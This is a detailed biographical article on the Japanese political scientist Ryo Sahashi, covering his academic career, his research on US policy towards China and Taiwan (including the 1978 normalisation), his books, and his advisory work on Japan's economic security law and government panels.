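# Ryo Sahashi: career, books and public views of a Japanese scholar of US–China relations

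## Education and academic posts, from student to professor

Ryo Sahashi (佐橋亮), born in Tokyo in May 1978, is a Japanese political scientist who studies how the United States has dealt with China and Taiwan. He teaches international relations at the University of Tokyo, where he is a full professor in the Institute for Advanced Studies on Asia. He began as a historian of the Cold War, working from diplomatic records, and later became a regular commentator on US–China rivalry and Japan's place in it.

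His subject goes back to the Chinese civil war. In October 1949 the Communist Party founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland, and the defeated government of the Republic of China fled to Taiwan. Keikichi Takahashi (2009) notes in *戦後アメリカ対中政策の起源* ("The origins of postwar American policy towards China") that the war did not end there, as the government in Taipei kept calling for the recovery of the mainland. Washington therefore had to deal with two rival Chinese governments. According to Junichi Abe in *米台「非公式」同盟* ("The 'unofficial' US–Taiwan alliance"), the Truman administration had given up on Taipei by 1949, but when the Korean War broke out in June 1950 it sent the Seventh Fleet to keep the Taiwan Strait neutral, and Taiwan survived under American protection. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, went secretly to Beijing, and that October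 the People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations. Beijing refused to let other states recognise both governments, so Japan broke with Taipei when it established relations with Beijing in September 1972, and the United States did the same in January 1979.

The United States kept its ties with Taiwan without formally recognising it. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the supply of defensive weapons. In an essay on past crises in the strait, Nishikawa stresses that Washington has always avoided saying whether American forces would fight for the island. This "strategic ambiguity" accompanies America's "one China" policy, under which it recognises only Beijing as the government of China. For decades, Washington pursued engagement with Beijing, drawing China into trade, institutions and regular diplomacy in the hope of a cooperative relationship. In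 the late 2010s it turned to strategic competition and came to treat China as a long-term rival. In a lecture outline, *米中関係と台湾海峡* ("US–China relations and the Taiwan Strait"), Sahashi (2022) described engagement as abandoned and the rivalry as fixed, but noted that the Biden administration still wanted to avoid a clash and had kept both the "one China" policy and the ambiguity. In a book chapter, *アメリカの台湾政策* ("America's Taiwan policy"), Sahashi argued that Washington had substantially revised its policy even while staying within "one China", and had stopped acting as the power that restrains both sides of the strait.

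Japan's alliance with the United States is the cornerstone of its foreign policy, but China is its most important trading partner, according to *Caught in the Middle?* (2022), Shorenstein APARC's announcement of a Stanford webinar at which Sahashi spoke.

### Student years and the doctorate

The fullest record of Sahashi's career is *佐橋 亮*, the Japanese-language faculty page of his institute at the University of Tokyo, which lists his degrees, posts and prizes by year. He graduated in 2002 from International Christian University, a private university in Tokyo, where he studied international relations in the College of Liberal Arts. He spent his junior year at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to *Ryo Sahashi*, a Shorenstein APARC profile from his later stay at Stanford. In 2001 he won his first prize, the Foreign Minister's Award, in an essay competition that the Foreign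 Ministry ran jointly with a citizens' diplomacy association.

He received his master's degree from the University of Tokyo's Graduate Schools for Law and Politics in 2004 and stayed on for the doctorate. He had a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, the main public funder of academic research, which came with ¥2.8 million in research money over three years. According to KAKEN, the national database of research grants, his project, *アメリカ・拡散対抗制策の起源*, was on the origins of American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, studied through the Johnson administration's response to China's nuclear programme. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, less than a year into Lyndon Johnson's presidency.

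Sahashi's research soon centred on Taiwan. In June 2005 he gave a paper to the Japan Association for Taiwan Studies on Johnson's policy towards Beijing and Taipei. Its title referred to "coexistence within confrontation" with Beijing and "containment" of the Nationalist government in Taipei, a US ally. In May 2006 the association's journal published his article on the same administration, with a title about credibility and self-restraint. The association gave him its prize in 2007, probably for that article. *Ryo Sahashi*, a staff profile from the Japan Center for International Exchange (JCIE), calls the prize a distinguished paper award. By September 2006 he had also published a survey of research on Nixon and Kissinger's diplomacy, so his project was already extending from Johnson to the opening to China.

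Sahashi's dissertation is titled *台湾海峡両岸に向かい合うアメリカ:冷戦の前哨における信頼性と安定の均衡の追求*, roughly "America facing both sides of the Taiwan Strait: the pursuit of a balance between credibility and stability at an outpost of the Cold War". It became the basis of his later work on how Washington tried to reassure Taipei without being drawn into a war with Beijing.

Sources disagree about when Sahashi received his doctorate. JCIE dates the PhD to 2008. The University of Tokyo dates the dissertation to 2008 but the degree, a doctorate in law, to 2009, and *佐橋 亮*, on the site of the university's public policy school, also gives 2009. He most likely submitted the thesis in 2008 and received the degree in 2009, which is also the date of the special award he won from the graduate school for an outstanding doctorate in law.

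### First posts, Canberra and Kanagawa

From 2006 to 2008 Sahashi held a security studies fellowship from the Research Institute for Peace and Security, a Tokyo think tank. In 2007 the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy appointed him to a fixed-term post as project assistant professor. In 2009 he went to the Australian National University in Canberra as a postdoctoral fellow in its Department of International Relations. The same year he took up a second fixed-term post at the University of Tokyo, in the Policy Alternatives Research Institute.

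During his time in Canberra, Sahashi began writing about the alliances and regional bodies of contemporary Asia alongside his work on the history of Washington's Taiwan policy. In December 2009 the Australian National University published his working paper on a "three-tier approach" to analysing security arrangements in the Asia-Pacific, which he developed into book chapters in Japanese in 2011 and in English in 2012. He continued his historical work in a June 2010 article on the start of the US–China rapprochement, which reused his dissertation's formula about credibility and stability.

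In April 2010 he took his first long-term university post, as associate professor in the law faculty of Kanagawa University in Yokohama. He also taught at Keio and Aoyama Gakuin universities in Tokyo, according to a speaker biography in the Asan Institute's *Asan Plenum*, from a policy conference in Seoul. In 2010–11 he held a fellowship run by the Tokyo Foundation and the German Marshall Fund of the United States. The United States-Japan Foundation's *Forum Contributors* lists him in the 2010 and 2011 classes of the foundation's leadership programme.

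Sahashi was a visiting associate professor at Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center from April 2014 to March 2015. He planned to write a book there on American strategy towards China, Taiwan and Northeast Asia since the Cold War, but the book he published in December 2015, *共存の模索* ("In Search of Coexistence"), was a history of the United States and the two Chinas during the Cold War. In June 2015, Kanagawa's law journal published his long article on the normalisation of US–China relations and what he called the "incomplete settlement" of the Taiwan question. He was also a visiting professor that year at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university in Mexico City, in a chair named after Shigeru Yoshida, Japan's prime minister for most of the first postwar decade.

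Kanagawa gave him its academic award in 2016 and made him full professor and director of its Center for Asian Studies in 2018. He left both positions in March 2019. His researcher entry in the KAKEN grants database, *Sahashi Ryo*, still lists a Kanagawa professorship for 2026 next to the Tokyo one. This looks like an outdated affiliation, since the university records and his later biographies all list Kanagawa as a former employer.

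### The Institute for Advanced Studies on Asia

In April 2019 Sahashi returned to the University of Tokyo, Japan's leading university, as associate professor at the Institute for Advanced Studies on Asia, where regional specialists study Asia from antiquity to the present. The post was nominally a step down from full professor.

In a statement from about that time, on the page *佐橋 亮* on the website of the University of Tokyo's information studies school, Sahashi divides his field into US–China relations and the East Asian security order, which he calls two sides of the same coin. On US–China relations, he writes that it would be more accurate to say he looks at China while watching American strategy and the politics and society beneath it. This matters for reading his work because his evidence on how Beijing makes decisions is mostly indirect. On the security order, his interests include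 the concepts of order, hegemony, alliance and crisis. He was then leading three group projects. One compared how different countries' foreign policies connect the United States, alliances and international order; another studied changes in the East Asian security order; and the third examined why US–China competition had turned advanced technology into a security question, and how this affected the world economy.

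He had also taken part in a large project on Taiwan's dependence on China, which the Tokyo political scientist Yasuhiro Matsuda led from 2016 to 2019. He and Matsuda later co-edited *Asia Rising* (2024), an English-language handbook of Asian history and international relations.

In 2022 Sahashi moved within the institute to its Department of Pan Asian Studies. He spent part of the year in Washington as a Japan Scholar at the Wilson Center, a research institute, and a visiting fellow in Asian studies at Georgetown University. The Wilson Center's *Past Japan Scholars* lists his appointment there but not its topic or months. It had ended by mid-November, when Shorenstein APARC introduced him as a former Japan Scholar.

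In 2023, Sahashi became a visiting fellow at Seoul National University's institute of international studies. That November, he spoke to the Korean Association of International Studies on whether East Asia's security architecture was nearing completion. In June 2024, a Seoul National University periodical published his Korean-language article on widening the partnership between Japan and South Korea.

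Sahashi was promoted to full professor in January 2025. That year he was also a visiting professor at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales (EHESS), a graduate school of the social sciences in Paris. It is less certain what he worked on there. Inalco's *Japan's Revolutionary military change continued* announces a talk by Sahashi at another Paris institution on why weak politicians had pushed through large changes in Japan's defence policy. The talk extends a 2024 article he wrote with the political scientist Ayumi Teraoka. The announcement is undated and does not mention EHESS.

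Several English-language profiles of Sahashi are out of date. The institute's own English page, the University of Tokyo's *SAHASHI Ryo*, gives his new title above a biography from about 2019 that says he is "writing his next book on US-China competition"; that book came out in July 2021. Inalco reprinted the same biography. Nippon.com's *Sahashi Ryo* still lists him as an associate professor. The Carnegie Endowment's *Ryo Sahashi* is more recent and correctly describes him as a tenured full professor, but it dates his edited volume on East Asian order after the Cold War to 2015 instead of March 2020.

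He teaches an English-language course on international politics in East Asia, which the public policy school shares with two other graduate schools. He also leads a seminar for law undergraduates and supervises doctoral students. For the autumn semester of 2026, he added a lecture course on international order in the College of Arts and Sciences.

### The 2024–26 project on East Asian order

Since April 2024 Sahashi has led a project on how the East Asian order came about. KAKEN's *The Historical Process of Development of the East Asian International Order* lists a budget of ¥18.46 million, of which ¥14.2 million goes directly to research. The project is funded for three Japanese fiscal years, until March 2027.

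The project starts from the criticism that most studies of the region's order concentrate on the years after the Second World War, when the United States established its dominance, and that few try to connect that period with what came before. Sahashi therefore uses two teams, one of specialists in contemporary international politics, who start from the present, and one of specialists in historical orders, who start from the past. Together they aim to trace the historical origins of today's order and the influence that older orders still have. The project also draws on non-Western international relations theory, which questions whether concepts built on European history fit other regions.

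The project has seven co-investigators. Naosuke Mukoyama of the University of Tokyo heads the historical team. The others include Takahashi, the Osaka historian of the "two Chinas" policy, and Tomohiko Satake of Aoyama Gakuin University, who works on Japanese security policy and had written with Sahashi before. The first year went largely to plan, with one overseas trip postponed. Each team held a workshop, and the project co-hosted five seminars with scholars from abroad. Although the project is on East Asia, one seminar dealt with the Amarna system, the diplomacy of the Near Eastern great powers in the second millennium BCE, and another with Chinese railway building in Africa. The group planned an international workshop to bring the two teams together in the second year, and journal articles, a conference panel and a public symposium for the third.

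Sahashi's own work under the grant has so far focused more on the present. It includes an October 2024 article in the Japanese journal *Asian Studies* on what he calls the "Indo-Pacific system", the American-centred network of allies and partners that faces China.

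## Books and research on the United States, China and Asian order

### Credibility and stability in the Taiwan Strait

Sahashi's early research examines how the United States stood by Taiwan during the Cold War without going to war with China over it. He describes this as a balance between credibility, the belief that Washington will keep its promises, and stability. American officials, he explains, long assumed that softness towards the communist powers in one place would lead to concessions elsewhere, so they often put more into a commitment than they stood to gain from it. Stability was a reason for caution, because the United States could not fight every local war, let alone an all-out war with China or the Soviet Union, and a promise firm enough to reassure Taipei might also have encouraged it to attack the mainland.

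He covered the period roughly one president at a time, with articles on Johnson (May 2006), the start of Nixon's opening to Beijing (June 2010) and Jimmy Carter's recognition of the People's Republic (June 2015). Judging by the titles on his faculty page, he moved from the term "self-restraint" in the 2006 article to "stability" in his dissertation, which describes Washington's aim as well as its behavior.

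Sahashi was also interested in how far historians could trust policymakers' own accounts. In his 2006 survey of work on Nixon and Kissinger, he noted that scholars had at first relied too heavily on Kissinger's memoirs because they had few documents, and that the gradual release of official papers had since made the negotiations largely clear. He found the same problem with the Carter years, for which most earlier accounts combined interviews and press reports with the memoirs of Carter, his secretary of state Cyrus Vance and his national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Michel Oksenberg, the China specialist on Brzezinski's staff, had written several papers assessing China policy at Brzezinski's request. Sahashi judged that these papers were meant to play up Brzezinski's role, and pointed out that parts of them reappear unchanged in Brzezinski's memoirs.

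This research led to his first monograph, *共存の模索* (In Search of Coexistence), which the academic publisher Keiso Shobo brought out in December 2015. The article on Carter, which appeared six months earlier, is about Washington switching diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and is a good example of how he works.

### The "incomplete settlement" of 1978

The "incomplete settlement" in Sahashi's title is the agreement by the United States and China to establish relations while their dispute over Taiwan stayed open. On 15 December 1978, the Carter administration announced that it would recognise the People's Republic as China's only legal government from 1 January. It would keep commercial and cultural ties with Taiwan through non-governmental channels and end its 1954 defence treaty with Taipei after a year's notice. In its own statement, Washington said it expected a peaceful resolution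 of the Taiwan question. It also told reporters that it meant to resume arms sales to the island after a one-year pause. Beijing's statement called Taiwan's return a purely internal matter, and Beijing protested against the arms sales.

Most explanations of the timing of US–China normalization are strategic. A study-group report from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a Tokyo foreign policy think tank, cites the decline of détente with the Soviet Union, which made China and the United States more important to each other, and Deng Xiaoping's rise to power. Sahashi accepts the Soviet motive but gives more weight to the US election calendar. Carter's advisers wanted to finish before the next presidential campaign began, and Sahashi thinks a deal by the end of 1978 became an aim in itself.

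Carter had started with firmer terms. In June 1977 his staff gave him three ways to handle the question of force. Washington could ask Beijing to declare that it would not use force against Taiwan. It could state its own hope for a peaceful resolution, ask Beijing not to comment, and end the talks if Beijing refused. Or it could recognise Beijing first, make the statement afterwards and trust Beijing not to criticise it. Carter wrote on the paper that the second option was the minimum.

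Vance went to Beijing that August and accepted China's three standing conditions: breaking relations with Taipei, ending the defence treaty and withdrawing all American troops. But he asked to keep American government staff in Taiwan unofficially, and he hinted at further arms sales by leaving them off his list of what would stop. Deng called the offer a retreat from the Ford administration's proposal. He would accept only the "Japan formula", the 1972 arrangement under which Tokyo kept purely non-governmental ties with Taipei.

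The political scientist Robert Ross argued that the Carter administration never meant this trip to move relations forward. Sahashi disagrees, because Carter had told a reluctant Vance to take a draft communiqué with him. He also doubts that Vance's terms made the trip fail. Deng had said China could still be patient, and Brzezinski reported to Carter that negotiations had begun. Then an American newspaper ran a leaked story that the Chinese had shown flexibility, and Deng publicly denounced the visit. Oksenberg later identified the source of the leak as the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had heard Brzezinski describe the secret cables. Sahashi says it is hard to prove who decided on the leak or why, but he thinks anyone in the White House would have known it would damage Vance's visit.

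Brzezinski's visit in May 1978 restarted the process. From July, Leonard Woodcock, a former head of the car workers' union who ran the American liaison office in Beijing, negotiated with the foreign minister, Huang Hua. In September Carter told China's representative in Washington, Chai Zemin, that the United States would go on selling Taiwan carefully chosen defensive weapons. Huang rejected this in October, and Woodcock began to think that arms sales might prevent an agreement. Carter pressed on, and in a short meeting with Woodcock and Brzezinski on 11 October he set 1 January as the target date.

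On 4 December China's acting foreign minister, Han Nianlong, accepted the date. He also agreed that Beijing would not contradict the American statement on a peaceful resolution, and called this a concession. But he repeated China's strong opposition to arms sales. Sahashi suspects that the misunderstanding began here. Having made one concession, the Chinese probably thought they had made clear that they would not give way on arms sales. The Americans had never expected open consent to the sales, so they took China's willingness to go ahead as tacit consent.

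Deng met Woodcock on 13 December and asked the United States not to sell arms to Taiwan during the treaty's final year. Woodcock understood this as a one-year pause. The next day he checked that Deng meant the period in 1979 when the treaty was ending, and Deng said yes, but neither mentioned 1980. But Deng wanted the sales to stop permanently. He asked Carter not to mention 1979 in public, because that would imply that sales could resume afterwards. Woodcock took this as a request to help Deng save face.

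The mistake emerged in Washington when Chai told Brzezinski he was glad that the arms sales would end. Brzezinski replied at once that the promise was for one year only. On 15 December, the day of the announcement, Woodcock had to go back to a furious Deng and argued that American recognition would change relations across the strait and help to solve the problem. Deng said he would raise the matter again later, but he let normalisation go ahead.

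Sahashi can follow this exchange closely because he had access to transcripts of about 50 hours of conversation on the negotiations, which Woodcock and Oksenberg recorded in 1981 and 1982. The transcripts, in an archive in Detroit, were still closed to the public in October 2014, but Woodcock's widow gave him permission to read them. His evidence for what Deng and his colleagues were thinking is weaker because it comes mainly from American records of what they said.

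He judges Carter harshly. He concedes that full agreement was probably out of reach and that Deng eventually gave way, but calls the result a windfall because nobody in Washington had planned it. In his view, two governments can agree to disagree only after careful preparation, and the haste of 1978 left Beijing with a lasting distrust of American dealings with Taiwan. The Americans also let the Chinese text use the same word for "acknowledge" as for "recognise". Washington had meant only to acknowledge the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, but later Chinese diplomats who worked from the translation read it as more than that.

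Some historians argue that Carter got the best deal Beijing would have accepted, but Rosemary Foot, one of the first to use the official documents, concluded that he could have got more. Sahashi is closer to Foot. He suggests that history might have gone differently if Washington had obtained even a tacit link between its arms sales and China's not using force. Deng in 1977 and Huang in 1978 both insisted that how China recovered Taiwan was nobody else's business, but Deng badly needed the agreement by the winter of 1978, and he backed down on arms sales when Woodcock pressed him. A better bargain was possible, but the evidence does not establish that Beijing would have accepted one.

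Credibility, which had so worried earlier administrations, mattered much less by this time. In July 1977 Carter asked his advisers how the world would react, and Vance told him that Japan would accept normalisation and Southeast Asia would welcome it. Most allies had already recognised Beijing. By contrast, when the same administration tried to withdraw troops from South Korea, it met fierce resistance because people feared for America's credibility. Some in Washington still worried about credibility over Taiwan. Vance insisted on ending the defence treaty under its own rules rather than breaking it, and as late as November 1978 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted continued arms sales and a Chinese promise not to use force.

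Congress then supplied part of what Carter had failed to get. It rewrote his bill on relations with Taiwan so heavily that the resulting Taiwan Relations Act comes close to the old treaty in places. Sahashi compares the two texts. In the treaty, each party declared that it would act to meet an armed attack on the other. The Act treats any non-peaceful attempt to decide Taiwan's future, including a blockade, as a threat to peace in the western Pacific and a matter of grave concern to the United States. It also requires the United States to keep the capacity to resist force. But these are statements of policy, and he stresses that they do not oblige Washington to fight. The Act still went well beyond what Beijing thought it had negotiated.

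He finds an optimistic assumption behind all this among the officials in charge of normalisation, who thought that the two sides of the strait would very probably settle their differences peacefully and that arms sales would gradually end as they moved towards unification. Neither Beijing nor Taipei shared this view. Taiwan became a democracy with its own identity, while China grew stronger and kept open the option of using force.

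### From engagement to rivalry

Sahashi's second monograph, *米中対立* (US–China Rivalry), is about how the China policy that began with Nixon and Carter came to an end. It was published in July 2021 in Chuko Shinsho, a paperback series for general readers, and its subtitle refers to America's strategic shift and a dividing world. He had been writing on the subject for three years. His faculty page lists seven pieces he published with the Tokyo Foundation between August 2018 and December 2019. The first is on the worsening American view of China. In another, he credits officials and Congress with leading the move to tighter regulation and discusses Donald Trump's part separately. In a third, he describes the advocates of a hard line as far from united.

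Trust became one of his main themes at this time. In a July 2020 book chapter on crises between the two countries, he wrote that their stability was fragile because it depended on political will. That September he gave a conference paper on how trust and distrust work in the relationship. In October 2021 he summarized the shift from engagement to competition in the monthly *Chuo Koron*. In April 2022 he wrote there of an "age ruled by distrust" and called for solidarity among liberal countries.

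He seems to have become surer that the rivalry would last. In March 2021, two months after Joe Biden took office, the *Sankei* newspaper ran an article by him under a headline to the effect that it was too early to conclude that the rivalry would continue. Newspapers usually write their own headlines, so this one may overstate his doubts. By November 2022 he was writing about structural causes that had not changed under Biden, and in July 2023 he argued in the *Nikkei* that a short-term thaw would leave them in place.

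Sahashi has examined the change most closely in relation to Taiwan, in three yearly chapters for JIIA. In the first, which covers the Trump years, he argues that both Washington and Beijing were now changing the situation in the strait, and that of the three, Taiwan under President Tsai Ing-wen most wanted to keep things as they were.

The second chapter, *アメリカの台湾政策（2021～22）* ("America's Taiwan policy, 2021–22"), covers Biden's first year. Sahashi found much more continuity with Trump than the change of president suggested. Both administrations wanted to stay ahead in technology and defend the liberal international order, and both prepared for a conflict over Taiwan. He dates the first signs of the new approach to about 2015, under Barack Obama. He thought it had become established even though Biden's team included no prominent friends of Taiwan. This is good evidence for his general view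 that the shift did not depend on one president.

In a 2022 talk outline, Sahashi listed four reasons why Washington cared about Taiwan. The first, the Cold War concern, combines the island's strategic position with America's credibility among allies. The others are Taiwan's democracy, its place as a chokepoint in supply chains, and its role as a test of whether a society can stand up to pressure from the mainland. Having this many reasons makes the policy harder to trade away than the one Carter inherited.

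In the third chapter of *アメリカの台湾政策（2022）* ("America's Taiwan policy, 2022"), Sahashi is more cautious than observers who concluded that American policy had changed fundamentally. He writes that American officials now met Taiwanese officials inside government buildings and that the "one China" policy was losing its substance. But the United States had not recognised the Republic of China, had made no promise beyond the Taiwan Relations Act and its other existing commitments, and took care not to suggest a fundamental change. He returned to the subject in May 2026 with a chapter on how Taiwan dealt with the Trump and Biden administrations during Tsai's eight years in office.

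### The Indo-Pacific system and East Asian order

Sahashi also studies the regional order as a whole. In March 2020 he edited *冷戦後の東アジア秩序* ("East Asian order after the Cold War"), a volume on how different countries have tried to shape that order. Three months later he and the political scientist Evelyn Goh published an article on how countries' views of the United States and its alliances relate to changes in the international order. He had reviewed two of Goh's books, one on the American rapprochement with China and one on the struggle for order in East Asia.

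Sahashi uses the term "Indo-Pacific system" for what has emerged since. He used it in a magazine article in January 2024, shortly after a US–China summit, arguing that the structural causes of the rivalry remained. The full academic version followed in October. Judging by its English title in KAKEN, he uses the system there to examine where Asia and the international order are heading. Such a system includes the groupings he had cited in 2022 as signs of Biden's reliance on allies, among them the Quad, which joins the United States with Japan, India and Australia, and AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. In January 2025 he and a co-author, J. Jeong, examined how South Korea and Japan had responded to American efforts to shape the system.

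A network with the United States at its centre depends on American willingness to stay there. According to KAKEN, Sahashi asked at a 2020 conference of the International Studies Association whether a less internationalist America was speeding up the transformation of the order. He published two articles on order in 2026. The February article, in a University of Tokyo Press volume on contemporary China, is about how China's growing power will change Asia and the world. The June article, in the yearbook of the Japanese Political Science Association, is about America and the East Asian order and is subtitled "when thin support is lost". This topic brings him back to the problem of his first articles, since allies who rely on Washington still have to judge how firm its commitment is.

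### Edited and translated books

Much of his other work appears in multi-author books. Two cover American administrations that were still in office at the time. *バイデンのアメリカ* ("Biden's America", April 2022), which he edited with Kazuto Suzuki, covers that administration's worldview and diplomacy. *トランプのアメリカ* ("Trump's America", August 2025), which he edited with Takeshi Umekawa, also covers domestic politics. Sahashi wrote the chapter "Era of Cooperation and Opposition" in *Asia Rising*, the 2024 handbook, and the chapter on international order in another 2024 volume, on basic concepts for understanding a world at a crossroads. In October 2025 he and two co-editors published the memoir of Hitoshi Tanaka, the Japanese diplomat who arranged Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi's visit to North Korea in 2002. The subtitle describes Tanaka as a diplomat who broke taboos.

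He has also brought American writing on China to Japanese readers. In June 2013 he supervised the translation of a book by the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg on the US–China contest for dominance in Asia. It gave Japanese readers Friedberg's case for seeing the two countries as rivals several years before Washington moved from engagement to strategic competition. In 2018 he and the political scientist Nobuhiko Tamaki translated a second work by Friedberg, on the challenge from authoritarian states. In 2020 he wrote a long commentary for the Japanese edition of a debate on whether China threatens the liberal international order.

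## Advisory work on economic security, technology and diplomacy

Much of Sahashi's advisory work concerns economic security, meaning policy that protects a country's supply chains, technology and infrastructure from foreign pressure or leakage. For most of the postwar period, Japanese governments put the economy ahead of security. In lecture slides on Japanese foreign policy, JIIA (2022) traces this priority to Yoshida, who refused to rearm while negotiating the peace treaty after the Second World War. He thought that building even one destroyer would ruin the budget, and he worried about antiwar feeling and the influence of former officers. He expected Japan to rearm eventually, but the priority became permanent after the 1960 unrest over the security treaty with the United States, when Prime Minister Hayato Ikeda shelved further revision of the treaty or the constitution and promised to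 double incomes.

Economic security means using economic policy for national security. The Nakasone Peace Institute's *経済安全保障に関する10の提言* (2023) ("Ten proposals on economic security") links the debate to disappointment that trade had not made China and Russia more like the West. Sahashi's 2021 book had described the end of the US policy of engagement, which rested on a similar hope.

### The economic security bill

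Sahashi testified in the Diet, Japan's parliament, on the Economic Security Promotion Act, the country's main law in this field. The cabinet approved the bill and submitted it to the Diet on 25 February 2022, and the Diet passed it that May. The law has four parts: securing supplies of critical goods, protecting essential infrastructure, supporting the development of advanced technology, and keeping sensitive patents secret.

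Junji Nakagawa and colleagues at the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2022) summarised the government's reasons for the bill in *経済安全保障法案の概要* ("Outline of the economic security bill"). Because industry had gone digital and medicine had advanced, a shortage of semiconductors or drugs would do more harm. Emerging economies had grown and production had spread across more countries, so Japan was less able to secure what it needed in a shortage. Infrastructure had also come to depend on complex computer systems, which exposed it to cyberattacks.

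Sahashi's faculty page lists him as an expert witness on the bill before the House of Representatives Cabinet Committee, but gives no date. He most likely appeared in spring 2022, because the page refers to the original bill. The committee also heard witnesses on an amendment on 14 May 2026, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026) ("On the deliberation of the bill to amend the Economic Security Promotion Act and other laws"), and the page is recent enough to include that hearing, but it does not mention an amendment. The entry is evidence that the committee wanted his expertise, but it does not summarise his testimony or show that he supported or changed the bill.

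The committee was considering a bill that left many details open. *経済安全保障推進法の審議・今後の課題等について* ("On the deliberation of the Economic Security Promotion Act and future issues") (Cabinet Secretariat, 2022) lists the main points raised in the Diet, including what "economic security" meant and how far the government could fill in the details later by order. On supply chains, members discussed which goods should qualify for support, with semiconductors, batteries, medicines, palladium and fertiliser among the candidates. On infrastructure, they debated how to protect the public without restricting business too much, and whether the rules should cover smaller firms.

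The technology part raised a problem for universities. Japan invested clearly less in advanced technology than the United States, Europe or China, and this was a reason for the state to do more. But researchers who joined the new public–private councils might have to keep secrets. Members asked whether researchers could still publish their results and whether the state might draw them into military work. Sahashi soon worked on a similar problem in a project for the Foreign Ministry.

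On 10 June 2026, the Diet passed an amendment extending the law's infrastructure rules to medical care. In the debates, members also raised the risk of cyberattacks using increasingly capable AI.

### The land-use council and other government panels

Sahashi's best-documented government post is his seat on the Cabinet Office's council on land use (土地等利用状況審議会). The council works under a law meant to prevent people from using land around important facilities or on remote border islands in ways that interfere with the facilities or with the islands' role.

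According to the government's description, the council was created on 1 June 2022. It considers which areas the government should designate for monitoring and which of them need the stricter status of "special monitored area". It also considers which civilian facilities the law should protect and what the government should recommend to people whose use of land in a monitored area causes concern. It can send its own opinions to the prime minister. The council has up to ten part-time members, who serve two-year terms and must be experts in fields such as law, international affairs or land management.

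Sahashi presumably covers international affairs on the council. The other regular members on the Cabinet Office's list of 1 April 2025 are mostly academics, including several legal scholars, along with a television commentator and a land specialist from the Tokyo Foundation. Akira Morita, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the council. The six additional expert members include a former commandant of the Japan Coast Guard. An earlier, undated list gives Sahashi's title as associate professor, so he had joined by the end of 2024. The council gives its advice as a body, so his membership alone does not show which decisions he influenced.

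This council belongs to the Cabinet Office, although Carnegie's profile of Sahashi places it under the Cabinet Secretariat. The confusion may come from his place on a separate Cabinet Secretariat panel on rules for land purchases by foreigners. The council's duties concern how people use land near sensitive sites, while the newer panel considers who may buy land.

He also sits on an industry ministry panel on strengthening Japan's manufacturing base in view of geopolitical risk. He had earlier written about such risks for business readers, in the opening chapter of a June 2022 book on risks in East Asia from the *Nikkei*'s publishing arm. He is a member of the Foreign Ministry's advisory board on science and technology diplomacy and advises on the ministry's evaluation of the semi-independent public agencies it oversees.

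His past appointments were further from his own field. He was on the expert panel that the Prime Minister's Office set up for the fiftieth anniversary of friendship and cooperation between Japan and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2023. He was also an observer for defence on a board that advised the government's Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy on using evidence in policymaking. At the Agency for Cultural Affairs, he served on a committee on international cultural exchange.

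In October 2007, Sahashi wrote in the magazine *Foresight* that dwindling contacts between Japan and the United States could leave America without experts on Japan. In 2013, he called for more public diplomacy to help foreigners understand Japan.

Outside these domestic panels, Sahashi is on the register of experts and eminent persons of the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security. Carnegie describes him as representing Japan in this group. His interest in such bodies goes back to his time in Canberra. In April 2011 he published a long article on Prime Minister Yukio Hatoyama's plan for an "East Asian community" and how it changed while Hatoyama was in office.

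### The Foreign Ministry project on economic security

From April 2022, Sahashi led a research project on how the United States, China and Europe handled economic security and how Japan should respond. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, where he held a second affiliation, ran the project with a subsidy from the Foreign Ministry. The ministry planned for it to last three years.

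According to the institute's March 2023 summary of the first year, the project had 32 researchers, half of them in early or mid-career. Their task was to identify technologies and goods that might come under international controls, and to find supply-chain chokepoints, where one supplier or country could disrupt supply for everyone else. One team followed government policy. Another followed the technology and organised seminars on the bioeconomy in Japan and the United States, and on AI, semiconductors, energy and the successors to 5G in Japan and South Korea. The summary does not attribute a position on any of these topics to Sahashi.

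He took part in most of the public events. In July 2022 Robert Ward and Yuka Koshino of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, discussed Japan as an economic power caught between two larger ones. The project's discussions with British think-tank experts covered how Japan could keep its economy compatible with those of the United States and other like-minded countries, and how it could help write rules for cyberspace and outer space. In September the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung of the University of California, San Diego, spoke on what he calls China's "techno-security state" under Xi Jinping. An event in February 2023 covered the clauses in free trade agreements that let governments restrict trade on security grounds.

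The largest event, on 29 September 2022, drew 440 people. It was about export controls and economic security in international research, where sensitive knowledge can go abroad through a joint project or a visiting scientist. Sahashi spoke alongside Japanese officials from the National Security Secretariat, the Cabinet Office and the industry ministry. The American speakers included State Department officials and Harvard's chief research compliance officer. The symposium put governments in direct contact with the universities that have to apply their rules on sensitive technology to staff and partners.

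This project gave Sahashi more direct contact with officials than a seat on a large panel would. Foreign Ministry staff, including some from missions abroad, observed its five study meetings, and the group also held two international workshops. But the project's summary mostly lists new information and exchanges of views as results, and does not mention any particular policy change that came from the work.

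### Writing on trade and technology

Sahashi's own paper for the project, *米中経済対立とバイデン政権*, was on the US–China economic conflict and the Biden administration. He published a chapter with the same title in a February 2023 book from the Institute of Developing Economies, so the two are probably versions of the same work. The book is about how the conflict was reorganising international production and how East Asia was responding.

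He had been following the economic side of the rivalry since Trump's first term. When Washington and Beijing reached a partial trade agreement at the end of 2019, he called it a "small deal" in the title of a piece for the Tokyo Foundation. The next month, the *Yomiuri* newspaper ran his comments under a headline calling the improvement in relations superficial. In March 2020 he contributed a chapter to *技術覇権 米中激突の深層* ("Technological Hegemony: The Depths of the US–China Clash"), a book co-edited by the Japan Center for Economic Research. His chapter's subtitle describes a move in America's China policy "from engagement and support to competition and separation". Separation goes further than competition because it means cutting some of the ties between the two economies. That October he wrote in *Chuo Koron* about the trade war as seen from inside the Trump administration.

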